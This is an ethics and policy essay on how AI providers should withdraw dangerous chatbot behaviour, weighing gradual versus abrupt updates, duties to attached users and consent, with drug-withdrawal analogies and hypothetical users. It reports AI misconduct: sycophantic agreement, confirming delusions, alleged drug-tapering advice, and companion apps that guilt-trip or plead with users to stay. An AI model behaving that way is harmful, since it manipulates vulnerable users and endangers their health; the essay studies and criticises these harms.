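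A period with no reported harms is weak evidence that H is low. If harms happen independently at a steady rate and the provider sees none for n weeks, it can be about 95% confident that H is below 3 ÷ n a week. After three such weeks, it could conclude that H is below 1, which favours the fade. But this assumes that the provider hears about every harm. If it hears about only one in ten, it needs about 24 weeks without a report to be equally confident that H is below the threshold of 1.25. Reports can also take months to arrive. Mathias's family spent three months without information from the investigation into his devices, and the lawsuit followed in October, about six months after his death.

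### Removing the most dangerous part first

A provider can often avoid this choice by treating the most dangerous part of a behaviour separately. For example, if nine-tenths of the harm comes from a few subjects, such as medicines, self-harm and eating disorders, the provider can correct the replies on those subjects immediately, which causes one crisis, and fade out the rest over eight weeks. The total is then 1 + 5 + 0.4H, which is less than the total for abrupt removal until H reaches 10.

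Advice about medicines is a good candidate for immediate correction because a single conversation can do serious harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on parents who say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure drug that was keeping their daughter alive. Few people would miss this behaviour. Ruth, the invented widow, would lose nothing she valued if her assistant told her to ask her doctor about her tablets.

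A filter works less well when the harm is spread across many conversations. Ruth's old assistant agreed, night after night, that her sister was controlling. No single reply was alarming, so a filter would have had nothing obvious to block. The same is true of a chatbot that gradually confirms someone's delusions. To prevent these harms, the provider probably has to change the model's general manner, which is the change most likely to make it seem like someone else.

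Another option is to remove the behaviour immediately for the people at greatest risk and fade it out over eight weeks for everyone else. This helps less if the people at greatest risk are also the most likely to react badly to a sudden change. Suppose they would suffer 80% of the harms and 80% of the crises. Removing the behaviour abruptly for them causes 8 crises, fading it out for everyone else causes 1, and the old behaviour causes 0.8H further harms, for a total of 9 + 0.8H. If H is below 1.25 harms a week, this is worse than fading the behaviour out for everyone, and if H is above 1.25, it is worse than removing it for everyone at once.

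Splitting the users is worthwhile if the people at greatest risk would suffer 80% of the harms but only 40% of the crises. The total is then 7 + 0.8H, which is the best of the three when H is between about 0.6 and 3.75. A provider can make this more likely by offering these people human support during the change, which it might be able to do for a few thousand users even if it could not for millions. It would still have to identify them, either by a rough sign such as age or by analysing private conversations.

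### Whether a safer system has to be colder

The decision would be easier if a provider could remove a dangerous behaviour without making the system less warm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested whether OpenAI's newer models had lost the empathy that GPT-4o's users missed. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. The researchers ran every conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. Software based on a language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

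| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The differences in safety were clearer, and they were largest partway through the conversations. When an imaginary 17-year-old began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation with a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 10.

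However, the newer model was worse at avoiding unsafe advice in the conversation about panic attacks, where GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 and GPT-4o scored 9.68. GPT-4o consistently told people to talk to a doctor before stopping a medicine, which Ruth's old assistant failed to do. A provider that rushes to replace a model because it fails to recognise suicidal users may end up with one that gives worse advice about something else. Restoring a known version, as OpenAI did in April 2025, carries less of this risk than introducing a new one.

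The finding about empathy is encouraging but weak. All three models scored close to 9, so the scoring may have been too lenient to show differences between them. The study compared GPT-4o with the smallest GPT-5 model, through the developer API and without any shared history. No human checked the scores, which came from software owned by a company that one of the researchers founded. Above all, a ten-message conversation can't show how someone feels after talking to the same assistant for a year.

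The researchers suggest that people remember GPT-4o as warmer because its replies varied more, with some occasionally brilliant and others terrible. That would explain why a more consistent model can seem mechanical. But the data only partly fit this explanation, since o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's and nobody campaigned to save it. The researchers attribute this to few people using o4-mini for personal conversation, which is plausible but untested.

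An experiment that deliberately changed warmth gives stronger evidence of a conflict between warmth and safety. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, retrained five models to give warmer replies. The warm versions' error rates were typically 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions and rejecting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly if the user sounded sad. Models retrained to be colder showed no similar rise in errors, so the warmth itself was probably responsible.

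These results are compatible because Ibrahim and colleagues changed only one trait, whereas OpenAI's newer models differ from GPT-4o in many ways and may recognise a crisis better for reasons unrelated to warmth. The steering experiment described earlier, in which warmth and flattery rose and fell together, also adjusted an existing model. It seems possible to build a model that is both warm and safe, but difficult to make a warm model safe in a few days by adjusting its manner.

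In an emergency, a provider may therefore have to accept a colder system for a while and restore the warmth later, once it has tested a way to do so. Ruth's assistant might answer messages about her husband stiffly for a month and then improve. The provider should tell her that it is working on this, but it shouldn't promise that the old assistant will return.

### Two painkillers

Regulators have faced a similar choice with drugs that killed some people and relieved pain for many others. Co-proxamol was a common British painkiller that combined paracetamol with an opioid. A fatal dose was not much larger than a normal one, and between 1997 and 1999 the drug was involved in 766 suicides in England and Wales, about a fifth of all suicides by drug poisoning.

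In January 2005, a government committee announced that Britain would withdraw the painkiller co-proxamol gradually, by the end of 2007. Doctors were to stop giving it to new patients immediately and move existing patients to other painkillers, but patients who found it difficult to switch could keep taking it in the meantime. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2012) found in *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* that suicides involving co-proxamol alone, including deaths where the coroner could not establish intent, fell from 189 in 2004 to 131, 67 and 52 in the three years of the phase-out, and to 8 by 2010.

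The researchers estimated that the withdrawal led to about 500 fewer suicides by co-proxamol over six years. Doctors prescribed more of several other painkillers, but suicides involving those drugs didn't rise significantly. The total number of suicides didn't detectably change. A fall of about 21 deaths a quarter is hard to detect in a quarterly total of more than 1,100, so the study can't rule out that some people used another method.

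During the three-year phase-out, 250 people still died in this way, and a faster withdrawal would probably have saved some of them. Ireland withdrew the same drug all at once in January 2006. Corcoran, Reulbach and colleagues (2010), in *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital*, found that hospital visits for overdoses involving it were 72% lower that year than in the three years before. In England and Wales, deaths did not fall by a similar proportion from their earlier average until the second year of the phase-out. Deaths and hospital visits are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it favours Ireland's approach.

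Ireland's overdoses did not fall to zero immediately, although sales dropped by 99% in a year. Corcoran and colleagues suggest that this was because people still had tablets at home. Users have no leftover supply of a chatbot once a company switches it off, so the company gets the full benefit of acting quickly on the first day. However, neither study measured how patients coped with their pain, which is the best argument for Britain's caution.

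Under the British plan, doctors could stop prescribing the drug to new patients at once, because those patients did not yet rely on it. The same approach would suit AI systems well. A provider can keep new users off a dangerous version from the first day, even if it gives existing users longer. This has almost no downside and prevents more people from becoming attached to a version that will soon be withdrawn.

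OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller that many Americans crushed to snort or inject, is a much less encouraging example. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablets with ones that were hard to crush or dissolve. In theory this was an ideal safety update, because it removed a dangerous use while patients who swallowed the tablets as prescribed got the same drug as before.

Many people who were misusing OxyContin switched to heroin after the tablets were reformulated. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change, and rose more in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They concluded that each opioid death the new tablets prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) reached a similar conclusion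 by comparing states. Heroin deaths rose more where more people had misused OxyContin before the change. The heroin supply was also changing in those years, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but both studies, using different methods, found that the reformulation increased heroin deaths.

The two drugs probably had such different results because people used them for different reasons. People who overdosed on co-proxamol had often taken whatever was in the cupboard, while people who crushed OxyContin every day needed an opioid and looked for another. A slower change might not have helped the OxyContin users, who needed treatment for addiction more than another eight weeks of tablets.

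### Where displaced users go

By the same reasoning, correcting dangerous advice that nobody was looking for should drive few people away from an AI system. Ruth, for example, didn't choose her assistant for its careless advice about blood pressure. But someone who values a chatbot because it never contradicts them, or because it will play a romantic partner, has a reason to look for another that does the same if that behaviour is removed.

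Some users of Soulmate, ChatGPT and Doubao re-created their companions on other platforms, or tried to. A teenager who returns to Character.AI with a false age gets the version meant for adults.

The evidence that people end up somewhere more dangerous is much weaker. These accounts show that people moved, but not how many did or whether the new system had weaker safeguards. Nobody seems to have followed users from a restricted chatbot to its replacement and compared what happened to them. The worry is still reasonable, especially for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because future safety updates can't reach a companion that a user has moved there.

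The illustrative model can also include displacement. Suppose 30% of the harm would follow users to other systems and double there. Removing the behaviour would then prevent only 40% of H overall, because harm equal to 60% of H would occur elsewhere. Each week of delay therefore adds less net harm than it did without displacement, and the fade becomes the better choice below about 3.1 harms a week instead of 1.25. If half the harm followed users and doubled, removing the behaviour would not reduce total harm.

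That would be a stronger argument for keeping users by preserving what they valued, such as a companion's humour or its memory of their conversations, than for making the change slowly. People who want the old behaviour can leave in the eighth week of a slow change as easily as in the first, unless the provider has used the time to give them a reason to stay.

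## What does a provider owe to people who have come to rely on its system?

A provider may have commercial reasons to treat its users gently during a change, such as keeping their subscriptions. If it also owes them gentle treatment, it wrongs them by being careless, even if nobody cancels.

Omar, a hypothetical 34-year-old, has talked to Wren, a character in a companion app, most evenings for two years. The company has never promised that Wren would last, and its terms of service let it change or close the app at any time. Wren isn't dangerous, but few people still use the app, and the company wants to close it.

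The company might owe Omar a duty to continue, which would require it to keep Wren running. Or it might owe him a duty to end well, which would allow it to close the app but require it to do so with care, for example by warning Omar and letting him save his conversations. Most arguments that seem to support a duty to continue support only a duty to end well.

### Expectations without a promise

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that breaking a promise belongs to a wider class of wrongs, which concern the expectations we create in other people. He proposes four principles. The first, which Lee quotes in full in *Scanlon's Principle M*, forbids manipulating people into doing something by leading them to expect a return we don't intend to give, when we can foresee that they will lose significantly.

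The principle of due care requires us to avoid giving people reasonable but false expectations that could cause them significant loss if they rely on them. If we have already done so, deliberately or carelessly, the principle of loss prevention requires us to take reasonable steps to protect them from that loss. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that only the principle of fidelity, which covers promises and similar assurances, obliges us to do what the other person expects. Under the other two principles, we can warn or compensate them instead.

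The principle of fidelity doesn't apply to Omar's case, because the company never set out to assure him that Wren would stay. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, notes that a speaker can avoid this obligation just by adding "but I may change my mind", and the company's terms do much the same. The principle against manipulation would apply only if the company had done something like sell Omar a year's subscription after deciding to close the app within a month.

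Due care and loss prevention fit Omar's case better. He scrolled past the terms once, two years ago, but Wren has told him hundreds of times that it will always be there for him. No employee wrote those messages, but the company built the character and could have checked what it tells people. It is at least careless to let a product reassure someone every night about something the company may end next week.

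Omar can reasonably expect that Wren won't vanish overnight, though few adults would expect an app to last forever. If it vanishes without warning, he loses the chance to save what he wrote and to say goodbye. Scanlon's principles therefore give Omar a claim to notice, and probably to a refund for any unused subscription, but not to Wren's continued availability.

A related idea from law and political philosophy is the legitimate expectation. In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, Brown argues that for citizens to be justified in expecting a government agency to do something, the agency must have taken on responsibility for the decision and then created the expectation. An agency that has led residents to expect it to open its storm shelters has a prima facie obligation to do so, which weightier reasons can override. Brown has also argued that agencies that frustrate such expectations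 should compensate people for their losses.

On this view, an agency's first obligation is to do what people expect, which is more demanding than due care. Applying the idea to companies is a stretch, because agencies, unlike companies, exist to serve the public. It is most convincing when a company has said something specific. When Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o again, users could legitimately expect that notice, whatever the terms of service allowed.

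A company can easily avoid most of these duties by correcting the expectation. If Wren reminded Omar every month that the app might close, he would have no false belief for which the company was responsible. But he might be just as attached, and the closure might hurt him just as much.

### Vulnerability and care

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that our special responsibilities to children, friends or clients come from their vulnerability to what we do, rather than from anything we agreed to. He holds that the more our choices can affect someone's interests, the greater our responsibility to protect them. Only the company can warn Omar before the closure or give him a copy of his conversations, so on this view it should do both, and a disclaimer wouldn't remove that duty.

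There must be some limit on how much one person's vulnerability can require of another. A singer doesn't have to keep touring for the sake of her most devoted fan, even though the fan may be miserable when she retires. Goodin's argument may therefore seem to imply too strong a duty. This is a serious problem for a duty to continue, which could cost the company millions, but a much smaller one for a duty to end well, since giving notice costs very little.

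Goodin also worried that a relationship invites exploitation when one side alone controls something the other needs. This suggests that the company should look after Omar while he depends on it, and also make him less dependent, for example by letting him take his records elsewhere.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI assistants in *The Code That Binds Us*. They use four values to judge whether a person's relationship with an assistant is inappropriate: benefit, human flourishing, autonomy and care. Under care, they describe a visually impaired person who doesn't sign up for an assistance programme because an AI assistant already helps them find their way around the city. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, this person may be worse off than if they had never used it, because they passed up the programme. The developer faces little risk of comparable harm.

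Manzini and colleagues conclude that when people depend on an assistant for essential needs, its developer plausibly has more extensive duties than companies usually do. At the least, it should take steps to reduce the harm if it has to discontinue the service. It should also find out what its users need, and should not build products for needs it lacks the competence to meet. Five of the six researchers work at Google or Google DeepMind, so they are proposing duties for their own industry. They don't specify how long a developer should keep a service going or who should pay for it.

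### The duty not to abandon a patient

Doctors have much stricter duties than the software business, but even they may retire, move away or stop treating a patient. They must not abandon the patient when they do so. The American Medical Association's code of ethics asks a doctor who withdraws to tell the patient early enough to find another doctor, and to help transfer the patient's care where appropriate.

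The company that provides Wren sold Omar conversation and did not take responsibility for his health as a doctor would. Its duty would be closer to a doctor's if it had advertised Wren as a treatment for depression. Manzini and colleagues are similarly cautious. They claim only that some of the moral reasons behind professional rules apply to developers, not that the rules themselves apply directly.

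One of those reasons is that people need time to find an alternative, which applies to Omar as much as to a patient. Another is that nobody should abandon someone during an emergency. If Omar writes about suicide on the app's last evening, the company should make sure he can reach a person who will help, even if the app still closes at midnight.

### When the provider encouraged the dependence

So far, Omar has grown attached to Wren without any pressure from the company. Some companion apps push people to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tested six popular ones by having a language model chat briefly with each app's companions and then send a scripted goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people judged whether each of the 1,200 replies, 200 per app, was manipulative.

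| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others claimed to need the user or described grabbing the user by the arm. The only app with no manipulative replies was Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which shows that a provider can avoid such replies.

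The researchers then tested some of these replies in experiments. In the first, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Those who received a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds for those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing". In a second experiment, this line worked about as well after a five-minute conversation as after a longer one.

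In the third experiment, people said they would be more likely to quit an app whose companion begged or used force. The "one more thing" line, which kept people longest, did not have this effect, so companies can't rely on customers' complaints to learn that the tactic is wrong. But staying an extra minute and a half is not dependence, and the researchers did not follow anyone long enough to see whether such replies lead to it.

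For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats in a diary. One participant told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. Another said that quarrels with her AI boyfriend quickly used up her free messages, so she had to pay to continue.

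Leaving a companion could be hard. One woman decided to delete her app after an exam, but the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything." Another tried to break up with a companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself. A user had based that companion on a mentally ill character from a book, so the company may never have intended the threat, but it scared the woman and left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

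Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns, because they benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They recommend that AI companions accept a break-up gracefully. The participants chose which excerpts to share, and some had already posted about their relationships online, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

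If Wren had behaved like this, the company would owe Omar more. A passer-by who finds an injured cyclist should call an ambulance, but the driver who knocked the cyclist down owes more than that. A company whose companion pleads with people to stay is more like the driver, and it also profits from the pleading. It would owe more even if it had only been careless, and more still if it had deliberately designed the companion to plead.

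However, the company would not acquire a duty to keep Wren as it was, because that would also keep the pleading. It should stop the pleading at once and spend more on helping people cope with the closure, for example by paying trained staff to talk to them for some months after the app closes.

### Relationships designed without an ending

People can find it hard to leave an AI companion even if it never pleads with them to stay. Knox and colleagues argue that AI companions lack natural endpoints. People move away, change their priorities or die, but a companion can stay the same for as long as the company runs it. They quote a Replika user who worried what would become of the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. The user had come to feel responsible for it and saw no good way to stop.

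Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could give companions an ending, for example by having the companion slowly become more independent or by bringing its story to a conclusion. Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, offer a small precedent. Children were upset when a neglected one died, but some later Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left. These ideas are untested. Omar might well hate it if his companion left after two years, and the researchers acknowledge that human endings can also cause great suffering.

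Still, the lack of an ending is partly the company's choice. If it sells a relationship that can end only when the user leaves or the servers stop, it should plan for a shutdown before it sells the first subscription. Knox and colleagues mention insurance that would keep the necessary servers running and contracts that would require a company to publish its software.

### Whether others share the responsibility

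Responsibility for a loss need not fall on the company alone. *I don't Want You to Die* showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children distressed by the shutdown of their Moxie robots, and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants named the company most often, but also blamed parents, software developers, marketers and the government. Democrats tended to emphasise the company's failures, while Republicans emphasised parents' decisions.

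Participants were almost evenly divided over whether the service should have to continue, and many were unsure. Supporters suggested a final software update that would let the robot do a few basic things without the company's servers. Some parents wanted a managed phase-out and a counsellor for the children. The survey didn't specifically sample the affected families, and a video of crying children probably made people more inclined to blame someone. The survey also can't settle what the company owed, since most people could be wrong about that.

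The answers suggest a sensible way to divide the work. A parent can comfort a child and explain that the robot isn't alive, but can't rewrite its software. Similarly, Omar is responsible for how he spends his evenings, and his friends may be able to help him, but only the company knows the closing date.

### The case against a duty

There is a good case that the company owes Omar nothing beyond what he has paid for. He is an adult who accepted terms that allowed the company to close the app. Each month he paid for a month of Wren and got it. If he had wanted a guarantee, he could have looked for a company that sold one, probably at a higher price. Ignoring the terms now would treat him as someone who can't make his own bargains.

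Companies do not owe anyone a product forever. When a café closes or a television series ends, the people who loved it are sad, but nobody has wronged them. One participant in the Moxie survey described the company as a business with an obligation to its shareholders, and others thought learning to cope with loss was part of growing up.

Keeping Wren running also costs money, and other people may have to bear that cost. Suppose the app costs $3 million a year to run and still has 5,000 users, or $600 per user. If each user pays $100 a year, other customers must cover the remaining $2.5 million, or the company has less to spend on making its newer systems safe. A demanding duty to existing users could also discourage small companies from offering companions at all, including to people who would have benefited.

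Finally, honouring an unhealthy attachment may deepen it. Some participants in the Moxie survey opposed continued service because they thought children should be with other children, and one feared "an addiction of sorts." If Omar has stopped seeing his friends because of Wren, another year with Wren could make it harder for him to go back to them.

These objections are strong against a duty to continue, but much weaker against a duty to end well. Manzini and colleagues point out that people often don't read terms of service and can't foresee everything an assistant may come to mean to them. Omar accepted the terms when Wren was a novelty. Whether that amounts to consent to a later change is a separate question, but even a clear right to end something doesn't make every way of ending it acceptable. An employer who is entitled to dismiss someone can still behave badly by doing it in front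 of the whole office.

The café comparison also supports giving notice. A decent owner puts up a sign a few weeks before closing, and the regulars can arrange to meet somewhere else. Omar needs notice more than they do because he can't meet Wren anywhere else.

The cost argument is weaker because notice and an export tool are cheap compared with running the app for another year. But a company that has run out of money can't pay for a good ending. Embodied, for example, told Moxie owners that it couldn't afford refunds. A company therefore has to set the money aside while it is still solvent. This would make companions slightly more expensive, but the people who rely on them would be paying for something they may need.

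The worry about unhealthy attachment is a reason to end the relationship, and perhaps to avoid long extensions, but not to end it without warning. Similarly, a doctor who wants a patient off sedatives should not cancel the prescription overnight. The company is also a poor judge of whether Omar's attachment is unhealthy, because it may start to think so when Wren becomes expensive.

### When a provider must continue

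A provider plausibly still has a duty to continue in a few cases, where it has promised to or where someone would otherwise lose an essential ability.

| Case | Does the provider have to continue? | What should it do when it ends or changes the service? |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's app no longer makes money | No | Give notice, an export tool and a refund for unused time |
| The same app, with a companion that pleaded with users to stay | No | Stop the pleading at once and pay for human support as well |
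| A company promised service for life and took payment for it | Yes, while it can | Compensate customers if it can't keep the promise |
| A blind person gave up other help because of an assistant | Yes, for long enough to arrange a replacement | Help the person set up the replacement and check that it works |
| A companion encourages users to stop vital medicines | No, it should remove the danger at once | Explain the change and support those it upsets |

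The blind person's case is the hardest. If no replacement exists, the provider could have to run an old assistant for decades for a handful of people, which seems too much to ask of one company. But a few weeks' notice would be almost useless to someone who can't cross the city without the assistant. A reasonable compromise would be a long fixed period, perhaps a year, in which the provider keeps the assistant working and pays towards the search for other help. After that, the responsibility should pass to the public services that help disabled people, which should know well before then that they will have to take over.

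## Does a safety update need the users' consent?

A provider can owe its users notice of a change and help with it without needing their permission to make it. Consent is a much stronger requirement. If Ruth, the fictional widow whose assistant became less flattering, has a right to refuse the update, then the provider wrongs her by going ahead after she says no, no matter how gently it does so or how much safer the new version is.

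Very few safety updates need users' consent in this sense, because nobody has a right to make a company keep giving dangerous advice. But the arguments for consent support giving users a say in how a change happens, and in a few cases the provider has to ask for their consent.

### What counts as consent

Bioethicists commonly hold that consent is valid only if the person receives the relevant information, understands it, is competent to decide, decides voluntarily, and authorises the act. Failing to object is not enough to authorise it. *Physician-Investigator, Research Coordinator, and Patient Perspectives on Dual-Role Consent in Oncology* describes consent to research as a process that starts when someone first approaches a potential participant and ends with a voluntary decision.

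Ruth accepted the terms of service when she signed up, but this meets few of the conditions for consent. The terms allowed the company to change anything at any time, but did not describe this update. She also accepted them before she could know what the assistant would mean to her. If the company now shows her new terms, she must accept them or lose the assistant, so her choice is hardly free. Her competence is not in doubt, but she authorised only her own use of an app.

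The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguish between really authorising something and only following an institution's rules for obtaining consent. A signature may satisfy a hospital's rules even if the patient understood nothing. Tapping "I agree" is often consent in this second sense, so it is poor evidence that Ruth agreed to this update. It may still affect what the company can legally do, though EU law limits how a provider can change a digital service during a contract.

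Opioid prescribing had a similar problem. In *Ethics of Informed Consent for Opioid Discontinuation* (2018), Anna Lembke, who runs Stanford's training programme in addiction medicine, said that for most of three decades prescribers had not given patients the information they needed. Doctors had been taught that the risk of addiction was below 1%, so patients agreed to start the drug without knowing how hard it might be to stop.

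Who asks for consent also matters. When a doctor runs a study, the American Medical Association advises that someone else seek consent from the doctor's own patients. AI providers should take a similar precaution. If Wren, the hypothetical Omar's companion, asked him "Will you let them change me?", he might refuse out of loyalty or agree just to please Wren. The company should ask him in a plain message of its own.

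### The case for asking

Changing an AI companion affects someone's private life more than most software updates do. Ruth tells her companion things about her marriage that she has told nobody else. Changing it without asking her would be like a landlord rearranging a tenant's bedroom while she was at work. He would owe her an apology even if he owned the furniture and the new arrangement was safer.

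Users also know things that the company doesn't. Wu points out that although a company has information about how its model operates, its users know what they use it for and what a change would break. Ruth could have told the company that she had relied on the assistant for her emails since her stroke, which a general test of the model would not have revealed.

Another argument comes from Kant's ethics, which holds that we must not treat people merely as means to our own ends. A company that presents a cost cut as a safety measure does this to its users, because its plan depends on deceiving them. But the argument has less force against a sincere safety update. Ruth's provider is trying to prevent a second stroke, so it isn't using her for some other purpose. The better complaint is that the provider is paternalistic, because it overrides a competent adult's judgement for her own good.

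In medicine, a competent adult may refuse even a treatment that would save their life. If Ruth can refuse her blood-pressure tablets, it may seem that she should also be able to refuse an update that makes the AI system keep reminding her to take them.

### The case against a veto

The right to refuse treatment protects people from having something done to them, but it doesn't entitle them to be given whatever they want. A patient may stop taking her tablets, but she can't require her doctor or an AI company to tell her that stopping is a good idea. If the company did tell her that, it would share responsibility for what happened next.

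The old version also affects people other than Ruth, such as the sister she stopped ringing, who never agreed to it. In a worse case, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion that a neighbour is spying on them, and the user has no right to accept that danger on the neighbour's behalf. A developer may then make a safety update without users' consent, just as a landlord who respects his tenants' privacy may let himself in to stop a gas leak.

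If every user had to consent, a provider could almost never change a shared system. Suppose that 10 million people use it and that each independently has a 99.9999% chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is 0.999999 to the power of 10 million, or about 1 in 22,000. The provider could instead keep the old version running for those who refused, but then the people most attached to that version would still be using it when the provider knew it was dangerous.

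Dependence may also distort the choice. Ruth might ask her assistant whether to accept the update, and because the old version agrees with her about everything, it would probably praise whichever choice she already favoured.

People who are attached to an AI system can still make sound decisions about it, as they do about homes and spouses they love. Wu found that 13% of the #keep4o posts that made a specific demand objected to stigma, including portrayals of users as addicted or delusional. A provider that dismisses every objection as a symptom of attachment will miss the ones that are correct.

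Children can't give valid consent alone. In medicine, a parent normally gives permission, and a good doctor also seeks the agreement of a child who is old enough to understand. This could work for some changes to children's companion chatbots, but a message to parents should explain the change without revealing what the child talked about. A fifteen-year-old may have told a chatbot that he is gay before telling anyone at home. Neither children nor their parents should be able to block an update that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

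### Tapering opioids against a patient's will

A closer parallel is a doctor who wants to reduce a drug that the patient wants to keep taking. *Is Nonconsensual Tapering of High-Dose Opioid Therapy Justifiable?* (Rieder, 2020) discusses the case of Mr T, who is 58 and takes oxycodone equivalent to 170 mg of morphine a day for pain from chronic pancreatitis. His longtime doctor has retired, and his new one, Dr G, thinks the dose is unsafe and proposes a taper. Mr T is terrified because he once ran out of pills and felt so ill that he didn't want to live.

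Rieder, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, accepts that patients can't normally demand drugs from a doctor, and grants for the sake of argument that a lower dose might be better for Mr T. But Rieder argues that reducing the dose without his consent would still be wrong, because continuing a drug is different from starting one. Mr T's body now depends on the opioid, so stopping carries risks that a new patient wouldn't face. And if the prescription was a mistake, doctors have already harmed him. Forcing him through withdrawal would harm him again, with no guarantee that he'd end up in less pain.

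Even expert tapers go badly for some people. Rieder cites a specialist clinic that tried to bring patients below 90 mg a day, or to move them to buprenorphine, a safer opioid. More than a third dropped out, and over half of those who completed the taper reported more pain. Dr G should therefore keep prescribing while she explains the benefits of a lower dose and tries to win Mr T's trust. If he never agrees, she may have to continue indefinitely. This argument applies only to stable patients. If Mr T's pain worsened or he showed signs of addiction, the risks of continuing might outweigh those of stopping.

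The case for overriding the patient is that a high dose can kill. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* cites evidence that people taking at least 100 mg a day have up to nine times the overdose risk of those taking less than 20 mg. A doctor who believes this may find it hard to keep prescribing a high dose.

The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (Brunner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows clinicians to taper without the patient's agreement in some cases, such as when the drug's risks to the patient significantly outweigh its benefits and discussion has failed to persuade them, or when the patient endangers others, for instance by passing the drug on. The clinician should consider the patient's objections and may suggest a second opinion. If the patient still disagrees, the clinician explains the decision, says that the next prescription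 will be for a lower dose, and then monitors the patient and adjusts the taper. A panel of patients had strong reservations about tapering without consent.

Other guidance on opioids mostly discourages tapers against a patient's will. The State of Minnesota generally doesn't recommend them. Practical Neurology's *Chronic Pain* advises doctors to avoid them and, if one is unavoidable, to make sure the patient is somewhere safe. The CDC (2022) tells clinicians to work closely with patients on a gradual reduction when an opioid's benefits no longer outweigh its risks, and not to stop the drug abruptly without signs of a life-threatening problem. Statistics can't settle whether consent makes a taper safer. Even *Association of Opioid Dose Reduction With Opioid Overdose and Opioid Use Disorder*, a study of 19,443 patients, compared how fast doses fell, not whether patients had agreed.

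In practice the disagreement is fairly narrow, because Rieder's exception for unstable patients covers many of the people for whom Brunner and colleagues would allow a forced taper. They still disagree about someone like Mr T, who is stable and competent but, in his doctor's opinion, mistaken. Rieder seems right about him, mainly because a doctor who keeps prescribing can also keep seeing him, warn him and give him naloxone, which reverses overdoses.

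But respect for a patient's wishes can become an excuse. *The constant conflicts of opioid prescribing* reports that every family doctor interviewed described continuing to prescribe opioids without clear grounds, and suggests that this may be a way to avoid open conflict. An AI provider could similarly keep a harmful version running because its users complain loudly, and call this respecting their autonomy.

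Rieder's argument is weaker for AI users than for Mr T. Losing a chatbot doesn't cause opioid withdrawal, and nobody at Ruth's provider checks each month whether she is taking her tablets. Without that supervision, keeping the old version available would be more like giving Mr T a lifetime's supply of oxycodone.

Like patients, users do have a claim on a provider that helped to cause their dependence. Ruth should have a large part in deciding how the change happens, even if she can't prevent it. In *Experiences of people taking opioid medication for chronic non-malignant pain*, patients described successful tapers as agreements. One told the doctor that two pills a day wouldn't be enough, and the doctor offered to try two and a half. An update that arrives for everyone at once doesn't allow for such agreements. In *Do Physicians Have Collective, Not Just Individual, Obligations to Respond*,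 Lown and Goldberg (2020) similarly warn that mandatory guidelines that leave out patients' preferences can distress both patients and clinicians.

### What GPT-4o's users asked for

The protests over GPT-4o are the best record of what users want when a company doesn't ask them, although they include only people who cared enough to post. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025, when OpenAI removed the model and then restored it. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment, for example by calling GPT-4o a friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. These figures include the 6% that did both.

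Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Of the posts that explicitly mentioned a lost choice, 31% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. There was no clear difference between the two groups in the use of the language of grief.

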